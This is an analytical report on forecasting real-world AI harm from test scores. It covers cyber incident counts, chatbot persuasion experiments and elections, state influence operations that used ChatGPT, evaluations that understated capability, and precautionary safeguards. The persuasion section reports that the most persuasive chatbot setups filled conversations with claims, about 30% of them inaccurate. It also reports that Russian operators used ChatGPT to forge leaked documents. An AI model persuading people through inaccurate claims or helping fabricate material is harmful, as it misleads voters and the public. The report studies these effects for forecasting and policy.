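Counts of victims from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports polls by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. Martin's *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (2026) analyses official British figures and data from "leak sites", where criminal gangs name victims to pressure them into paying. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security,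 technology and insurance firms, many of which help organisations after a breach.

| Source | Who is counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | US adults | June and September | Opinion polls | No detectable rise |
| Martin | UK organisations | July to September | Reports to the data protection regulator | Record 1,371 incidents |
| Martin | Organisations worldwide | October | Names on leak sites, collected by the security firm Sophos | Over 1,200, nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier |
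| Claims Journal | Clients of 16 firms | October | Firms' own records and interviews | Most firms up, many by 30% to 100%; two flat |

The counts could all be right, because they cover different people and different months. The polls ended in September, and most of the firms' increases are for October, which the industry calls "Black October". The polls also cover different kinds of harm. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, 32% of US adults had experienced at least one of six kinds of online scam or attack in the past year. The most common was a fraudulent charge on a bank card, which 48% had experienced at some point. Criminals can make such charges without finding a new software flaw, so polls of individuals mostly measure harm that the Mythos benchmarks were not designed to predict. Polls can also miss recent attacks, because a company's customers may not find out for months that hackers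 stole its files.

A poll can also miss a moderate rise by chance. An Epoch AI and Ipsos poll in March had 2,021 respondents, from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling postal addresses (Epoch AI, 2026). If two polls each had 2,000 respondents, a rise in the share of victims from 10% to 13% would be statistically significant about 85% of the time, but a rise from 10% to 11% would be significant less than 20% of the time. The polls are therefore good evidence against a doubling of attacks on individuals over the summer, but weak evidence against an increase of a tenth.

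### What the British figures include

The regulator's count of 1,371 incidents exceeded the previous quarterly record, set in 2023. The figure is provisional, though Martin reports that such figures rarely change much. In the four sector groups for which Martin gives figures for both quarters, reports rose 37%, from 495 between April and June to 676 between July and September. Reports from charities nearly doubled, while those from schools and childcare fell.

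The regulator knows only about incidents that organisations discover and choose to report. In the UK government's survey for 2025/2026, 43% of businesses said they had experienced a breach, according to Alston Privacy. That would be hundreds of thousands of businesses a year, but the regulator receives little more than a thousand reports a quarter. A small increase in organisations' willingness to report could therefore produce a record number of reports without any change in attacks. One breach at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file separate reports.

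The regulator put most of the incidents in a catch-all "other" category. Reports of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, have been falling for years, from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. But leak sites had named about 350 British organisations by mid-November, roughly 50% more than the year before. Criminals may be stealing data and threatening to publish it without locking any files, and it is unclear whether the regulator would count such a case as ransomware. Leak-site counts can also be wrong, because gangs may exaggerate their successes and have little reason to name victims that pay quickly.

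### What the security firms saw in October

Eleven of the firms in the Reuters survey gave a figure for the growth in incidents or described it as flat. The median rise was about two-thirds, but some firms compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, reported three times as many attacks as a year earlier, Kroll reported 72% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more, while Sophos and Huntress saw no change. Rapid7's count rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Kobie (2026) opens *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* by saying that breaches had doubled, although that was the top of the range many firms gave.

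Requests for help rose even faster than incidents at some firms. They tripled at Wiz, and calls from regular customers rose fivefold at GuidePoint Security. Requests overstate the increase in victims when firms are full, because victims who are turned away call another firm. On one day in late October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. If half the firms have no room and each victim phones firms at random until one accepts, 100 victims will make about 200 calls.

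A firm with no spare staff can't take on more work, so its case count may stay flat while attacks rise. Sophos's billable hours rose by 23% although its incident count did not rise, which could mean that each case took longer. Security firms profit from alarm about attacks, but the flat counts suggest that not all of them were exaggerating. The leak-site record also came from Sophos, so the same company saw a large rise in victims named by gangs and no rise in its own cases.

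### Whether AI caused the rise

A rise in attacks after Mythos does not prove that AI caused it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents between September 2024 and August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is an increase of about 130%, in a period that ended seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A rise of two-thirds in October 2026 is therefore smaller than the rise that at least one count of serious attacks showed before Mythos.

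Investigators also find it hard to tell what AI contributed. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports on research released in August, which suggests that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already know. If so, an attack carried out with AI may leave much the same traces as one without it. Kobie reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said hackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. Even if he is right, the hackers might have succeeded without it. Uplift is the difference AI made to the attack, and nobody can rerun the attack without AI to measure it.

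Restricted access probably delayed any effect. In April only Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview. Resilient Cyber reports that the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release in June. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by August researchers were more worried about cheaper models, whose hacking skills had improved sharply. Experts cited in the Reuters survey also blame freely available tools that let models carry out long operations with almost no human help. If criminals began using similar skills some months after the best model showed them in tests, that would fit an autumn surge. But the surge would also fit a few new gangs becoming active, and Sophos attributed the rise on leak sites chiefly to three groups and several smaller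 newcomers.

### How a heavily shrunk forecast would have done

In April 2026, a forecaster who gave Mythos's scores little weight might have predicted that discoveries and attacks would both continue much as before. The prediction about discoveries would have proved wrong within weeks. Disclosures of severe flaws reached three times their old record in June and five times that record in July, and even FIRST's specialists had forecast far too few flaws overall. Discounting a single benchmark made sense, but in April the forecaster also had test results from the AI Security Institute and partners' reports from real software.

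The forecast for attacks would have looked accurate until September. The polls found no detectable rise among US adults, ransomware reports in Britain kept falling, and no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. The record number of reports to the British regulator would have been the main evidence against it. By the end of October, the forecast would have looked too low for most of the firms that Reuters surveyed, though it would still have been right about Rapid7's severe cases.

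The shrinkage factor, b, depends on the date and on which victims are counted. Suppose the forecaster had taken the fivefold rise in disclosed flaws to imply a fivefold rise in attacks, with a base rate of no change. To match the median increase of two-thirds among the firms in October, b should have been about 0.3 (ln 1.67 / ln 5.1). To match the polls, it should have been close to zero. These values are rough because disclosed flaws are not a test score and the base rate is debatable. If attacks would have grown by 25% anyway, Sophos's estimate of this year's global rise in leak-site victims, the factor for October falls to about 0.2.

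The delay matters more than these figures suggest. Two forecasters could both have predicted little harm for the summer, one because criminals had no access to Mythos and the other because benchmarks are unrealistic. The first would have revised the forecast as similar models spread, but the second would have had no reason to. The summer's results could not show which of them had the better reason.

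The warnings may also have reduced the harm they predicted. Glasswing's partners repaired flaws because they took the model's abilities seriously, and Anthropic restricted access for the same reason. Epoch AI forecast in June that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A summer without such an increase does not count against that forecast, because access was restricted.

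The number of attacks is also a poor guide to total losses. On 29 October hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than three times the upper end of SaferAI's 90% range for annual damage in its ransomware scenario with 2025 models. That theft was a different kind of crime, and AI's role in it is uncertain. Even so, a forecaster who predicted the number of incidents exactly could have missed most of the year's losses by leaving out one such event. The security leaders' warning in March covered two years, so nobody can fully judge it before the spring of 2028.

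## Persuasion experiments and elections

Nobody can count how many votes a chatbot changed in an election, but researchers can measure how much one conversation shifts people's opinions. That covers one of the four steps between a score and harm, the step from the model alone to its effect on a person. Forecasters still have to judge how much of the effect would last outside a paid survey and how much of it would change how people vote.

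Some persuasion tests measure how persuasive raters think a message is, rather than whether it changes anyone's opinion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that OpenAI based its risk rating for the o1 model mainly on such judgments, and that these judgments rarely match how much messages actually persuade people.

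### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two rounds of messages, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. Afterward, their average agreement with the position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than among people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who initially disagreed, the difference was 15.2 points.

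Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of one model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots affect voters' preferences before real elections. More than 2,000 US adults talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland, policy conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and those with the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters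 2.3 points towards Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the chatbots moved opinion by up to 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. It is unclear why the effect was so much larger there than in the United States. Americans may have known both candidates too well to change their minds.

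Someone can warm to a candidate and still vote for the other one, so points on a preference scale can't be read as percentages of voters. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the US, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent rises were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and, with the standard chatbot, 7.2 points for Pierre Poilievre.

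Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as people do, the chatbots no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against them.

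Other experiments found less of an advantage for chatbots. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video or a real campaign advertisement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

### What stands between a conversation and a vote

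A chatbot can persuade people only if they talk to it. Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Participants in the experiments, by contrast, were already being paid to take a survey. Nature Asia (2025) adds that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics.

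Campaigns could reach more people by text message, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. But opponents can do the same. If both sides reach the same number of voters with equally good chatbots, most of the effects will cancel out.

The effects also fade, as the follow-up surveys show.

| Experiment | Opinion measured | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
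|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK policy issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Choice of candidate | Over a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | US immigration policy | 5 weeks | 38% or 57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK policy issues | Median of 10 months | About 15% |

The last figure represents a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). If the effect had kept fading at its first-month rate, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. The studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

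Finally, changing people's attitudes is different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition correlated at only 0.05 with the effect on signing. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. In the second study, telling the model to concentrate on facts about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures of eight strategies.

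Attitude tests may therefore be a poor way to find out which chatbot would change behaviour most. The rise in signatures was large, so the results don't show that attitude tests exaggerate the effect on behaviour. However, people could sign within minutes of the conversation, while a voter may have to act weeks later. In the 2026 comparison with canvassers, chatbots also raised charitable donations, but that effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

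### The base rate from real campaigns

Political scientists have tested ordinary campaigning in real elections by randomly choosing which voters to contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The average effect was also zero in their nine new experiments. The advertisements that Bailey and Torres mention had moved people about one point in surveys, so a forecaster who relied on those surveys would have overestimated a campaign's effect.

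PoliSciData describes two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable people. They also had an effect when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect tended to fade.

Careful targeting can make a large difference. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a group that ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting based on these experiments gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. A chatbot that holds thousands of conversations could make such experiments cheaper, which is one reason to expect better results than past campaigns achieved.

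Pack replies in *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results?* that British studies have found an effect of local campaigning, for example by comparing parties' spending. Those comparisons are weaker evidence than randomized experiments because parties spend most where they already expect a close result or a gain. The measured effect may also reflect higher turnout among a party's own supporters, which the zero estimate does not cover.

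The reference class matters here too, because the estimate of zero applies to choosing a candidate in a general election, when most voters have a party and hear from both sides. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, earlier field experiments found that long conversations with canvassers could durably change attitudes on particular issues. A forecaster should expect a chatbot to have a larger effect in a referendum on an unfamiliar question than in a presidential election.

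### An illustrative calculation

A rough forecast of the votes gained multiplies four numbers:

votes gained = shift in the experiment × share of voters reached × share of the shift that lasts × share of that which becomes votes

The shift is the change in the percentage of people who say they would vote for the candidate. The experiments suggest plausible values for the shift and for how much of it lasts. The 1% reach in the low case is close to the response to the Meta advertisements, but the other reach values and all values in the fourth row are guesses.

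| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the experiment | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Share of voters reached | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 15% | 35% | 40% |
| Share of that which becomes votes | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Votes gained per million voters | 8 | 440 | 6,400 |
| Conversations needed per vote | 1,300 | 110 | 31 |

In the middle case, the campaign gains 0.04% of the vote, which would matter only in an extremely close election. In the high case, it gains 0.64%. If all those votes came from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 1.3 points, enough to decide some national elections. The calculation leaves out any response by the opponent.

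The high result is about 850 times the low one, and reach accounts for more of that difference than any other factor. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general. Learning from a test that one model is twice as persuasive as another can at most double the forecast, but the estimated share of voters reached could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

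If the base rate is zero, the shrinkage factor (b) is the forecast effect divided by the shift in the experiment. In the middle case, a 5-point shift produces a forecast gain of 0.044 percentage points across all voters, so b is about 0.009. For voters who talk to the chatbot, b is 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.18. The first figure is so low mainly because 95% of voters never talk to the chatbot, which is no reason to doubt the experiment, so forecasters should keep the two figures separate.

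### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 using video advertisements. Each conversation cost them $2.39 to $3.68, including recruitment. They assumed that a conversation raised the chance of support by 5 percentage points, the effect they had measured after five weeks, so persuading one voter would take 20 conversations. At the same price per conversation, a vote would cost about $270 to $420 in the middle case above and $75 to $115 in the high case.

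The comparison with advertisements depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's effect in the survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the highest was 60%.

If both keep 14% of their effect, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot about $340 to $530. The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, because a person who chooses to type replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But in the researchers' transcripts, people recruited through Meta appeared to engage less than survey participants did. If advertisements do keep 14% of their effect, the chatbot would cost more per persuaded voter even with no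 discount.

Chen and colleagues also doubted that chatbot campaigns could grow very large. They calculated that showing their advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

### Influence campaigns and recent elections

Governments that run covert campaigns use AI mostly to produce material. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and that they were the first campaigns it had reported that it considered high-impact.

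The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. But local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, seem to have written much of the centre's research themselves. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of invented journalists, and also posted AI-written comments on social media, which attracted little attention.

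The comments were the easiest part of these campaigns to multiply with AI, and they seem to have achieved the least. The more successful methods relied on outlets and organisations that already had an audience. An official denial shows that a claim was noticed, but not that anyone believed it or voted differently. Outsiders also can't tell how much AI contributed, since Russia and Iran could have forged documents and invented journalists without it. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models.

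The effect of a campaign is even harder to measure when it repeats a popular opinion. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans could have reached that view from their own bills without seeing the comments.

Fears about elections have so far exceeded the evidence. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of research on AI and elections, argues against alarm, though it cites a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news.

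### Slow influence through everyday use

Studies of elections could easily miss a small effect. In the middle case, a conversation changes the votes of about 0.9% of the people who have it. To detect that reliably, researchers would need about 50,000 people in each of two groups. Testing several models or messages as well would take more people than the largest persuasion experiments had in total. Because ballots are secret, researchers would also have to rely on what people said about their votes.

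The effect of a general-purpose chatbot that leaned slightly towards one side would be even harder to study. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and non-users differ from them in many other ways, so there is no good comparison group. Nobody would need to pay for advertisements to reach these users. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a conversation at about five cents, so without recruitment costs their $48 to $74 per persuaded voter would fall to about $1. A campaign's own chatbot reaches few people, which justifies a heavy discount, but that reason would not apply to a company that controls a popular chatbot, or to a government that controls the company.

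Repeated conversations could also have a larger effect than a single one, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers still need to test this. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by one point, and a third of the remaining effect survives each month. The total would level off at 1.5 points. If instead 15% of each shift never faded, that lasting part alone would add up to 1.8 points after a year. The follow-up surveys can't show which pattern is more accurate, because they measured the remaining effect of brief experiments, not the effect of years of ordinary use.

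## Reasons to shrink less: weak testing, fast progress and unequal costs

Heavy shrinkage makes sense when scores overstate what people will do with a model. But testers sometimes get much less out of a model than its users later do, and an attacker may have a newer model than the one tested. Even a low forecast can justify an expensive precaution if the possible harm is large enough.

### Scores that were too low

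When Meta released CyberSecEval 2 in 2024, it concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, suspected that the test was limiting the models' performance. Meta had given each model the full text of a program and required it to reply with only the input that would break the program. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, run code, use a debugger and check their answers, in up to 16 steps per attempt.

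On one set of tests, these changes raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%, as mentioned earlier, and to 100% with ten attempts. Extra attempts alone helped much less, since 20 attempts under Meta's rules produced a score of only 20%. Adding just one sentence, which told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a flaw and exploit it, raised that model's score from 26% to 72%.

Better elicitation can also inflate a score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% on a second set of tests, but 55% after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut. They also warned that such puzzles leave out much of real security research. So although the 100% score showed that Meta had no grounds for its reassuring conclusion, it did not establish that the model was dangerous.

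Different testers can get very different scores from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR got 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next version, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the difference between the testers was ten times the improvement from one version to the next. Anthropic said the two organisations' scores were not directly comparable, which may explain part of the difference. Google DeepMind changed one of its own research scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

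In 2026 the largest known reason that tests understated capability was the computing budget. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that when testers raised the limit on each hacking task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Scores that stop rising as the budget grows can also mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the cause may be a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.

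One reply is that attackers may get less out of a model than professional testers do. This is plausible for special tools, because Project Zero's researchers had been working on theirs since mid-2023. It is less convincing for computing budgets, because the AI Security Institute found in tests on two simulated networks that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill. Tokens are also getting cheaper.

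How much weak testing understates a model's ability depends on the subject. Extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Evidence of weak testing in cybersecurity is therefore a poor reason to raise forecasts about laboratory advice or persuasion.

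Forecasters can correct for this bias before they shrink their forecasts, but the institute found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a correction based on older models may be too small. If heavy shrinkage is justified for other reasons, it also reduces the error from this bias. When the uplift implied by the scores is too low by a factor of seven, an unshrunk forecast is too low by the same factor, while a forecast with a shrinkage factor (b) of 0.25 is too low by a factor of 1.6.

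### Trials that may understate

Trials with human participants can also understate what a model can do. Many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used the models poorly, and 2026 models give better advice. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in an essay for METR that outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most biological and chemical evaluations test one AI tool at a time, although a real project could combine several. It concludes that nobody knows whether these evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

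However, real novices would often use a model poorly too. If a trial is meant to measure what an ordinary beginner can achieve, correcting every mistake would make the result less realistic. The average result matters less if a few unusually persistent people account for most of the danger. Suppose a model makes no difference to 99 novices in 100 but lets the other one finish a task that nobody could finish before. A trial of 77 people with the model would have a 46% chance of recording no successes.

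### Forecasts that new models overtook

Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. A forecast for next year has to allow for this kind of progress, which forecasters have often underestimated.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

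| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. But the same general progress in language models lay behind them all, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four. Even so, a forecaster who gave an achievement a low probability because no AI had managed it before would have been badly wrong, since every achievement has a historical frequency of zero until it first happens.

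The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every technology will beat expectations.

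Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. A past trend is a kind of base rate that describes how fast something changes instead of how often it happens. For AI capabilities, the trend is a better starting point than the level models have already reached.

Even a forecast that extends the current trend can be too low. The AI Security Institute's eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks would have meant a 2.8-fold rise in a year. Its revised doubling time of 4.7 months means a 5.9-fold rise, and the next models exceeded that trend too. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, they succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's limited test suite. The institute says the longest of these takes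 12 hours, so the suite could not measure how far the models' abilities extended beyond that.

The tournament gives less reason to abandon base rates for harm. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, and an AI-assisted disaster would also be rare. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the size of a rare risk. The chance of three years without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 1% and over 99.9% if it is 0.01%, so the no-change rule would probably look right in both cases.

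Accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with forecasters' views on long-term risks, so the results don't show that those who underestimated AI's progress were wrong about its dangers.

### When a small risk justifies a precaution

A forecast estimates how likely a harm is. Deciding what to do about it also requires an estimate of how bad the harm would be and what a precaution would cost. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would remove a tenth of the risk. The expected saving is:

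yearly probability × 0.1 × $1 trillion

At a risk of 0.3%, the precaution saves $300 million a year on average. At 0.2% it saves $200 million, and at 0.1% it just covers its cost. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. In this example, that drop would not change the decision. The 15 most accurate forecasters, whose median fell to 0.10%, would be at the break-even point.

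Disagreement among forecasters can strengthen the case for acting. The middle half of the panel's first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. A decision-maker who thought those two figures equally likely to be right would estimate an average risk of about 0.5%, and the precaution would save about $500 million. Almost all of that saving comes from the high estimate. At the panel's median of 0.3%, the saving would be $300 million.

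Shrinkage still affects which precautions are worth their price. In the earlier calculation, a fourfold uplift raised a 0.3% outbreak risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and the laboratory estimate of 1.42× raised it by about 0.04 points. A safeguard that blocked half of this added risk would save about $1.5 billion a year in the first case and $200 million in the second. The safeguard is worth buying in both cases if it costs $100 million, but a forecaster who shrinks would reject it at $500 million.

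In such calculations, the least well-supported number is often how much the precaution reduces the risk. If the precaution removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a yearly risk of 1%, well above both of the panel's medians. Without evidence that precautions work, people could justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough disaster.

Unequal costs are also a poor reason to exaggerate the forecast itself. A regulator who raises an estimate to be safe, and then acts at a low threshold because underestimates are worse, has allowed for the same danger twice. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, accepts that underestimating a model may be worse than overestimating it, but warns that penalising only underestimates would encourage developers to overstate their models' abilities. Chan suggests that regulators could also assess the reasoning behind a forecast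 or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan mainly proposes testing the forecasters. A regulator would give a developer the results of some tests, describe a new set, and ask it to predict which tasks the model would pass. If the developer did little better than chance, that would show it didn't understand how far its results applied, and the regulator could demand more testing or stricter monitoring. This would catch some overconfidence, but it wouldn't measure how well developers can predict harm from test results.

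### Acting before the danger is certain

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests. Some outside testers also said it behaved unlike any model they had tested. The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers to block a narrow range of content. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

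In June, OpenAI took a similar position in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, and admitted that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions. In July, it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its High threshold in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

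That summer's laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, but this does not show that the companies were wrong to act. They did not have the result when they acted, and the trial could not rule out a gain of several percentage points. Waiting also risked giving an attacker dangerous help that could not be taken back, whereas a filter can be removed later.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and said, in an amended filing with the US securities regulator, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on expectations avoids the delay between a test and the models that follow it, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

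A rule that requires action unless danger can be ruled out depends on what counts as ruling it out. Stein-Perlman complains that companies seldom explain this. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices meaningfully, but did not explain why test results that matched or beat human experts didn't show that they already could. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, remained below the threshold, but mostly did not explain what its test thresholds meant. Without such explanations, a company could use a cautious-sounding rule to justify almost any decision.

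### Regular trials, with safeguards ready

In an essay for METR, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what novices can do. Between trials, developers would keep running quick tests on each new model. They would have safeguards ready and decide in advance which results would require them. Good filters take months to develop, so a developer that waited for an alarming trial result before starting would have to delay its model or release it with hurried protections.

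The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Two such trials a year would cost about $4 million, much less than the $100 million precaution in the example. Righetti puts the cost of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding skilled people.

Even trials every six months would lag behind the models. The length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows 2.4-fold between trials. The plan also assumes that companies can tighten safeguards after release. Righetti accepts that the plan does not work for models that companies cannot withdraw, or where even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. Trials of how AI helps expert teams, which could matter more for the worst attacks, would be much harder to run.

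### The sceptics' case

Sceptics want evidence of how AI would lead to harm before governments write rules to prevent it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public studies and found much of the concern speculative. An early study had reported that chatbots could help students plan a biological attack, but it had no comparison group of students using only the internet. RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details.

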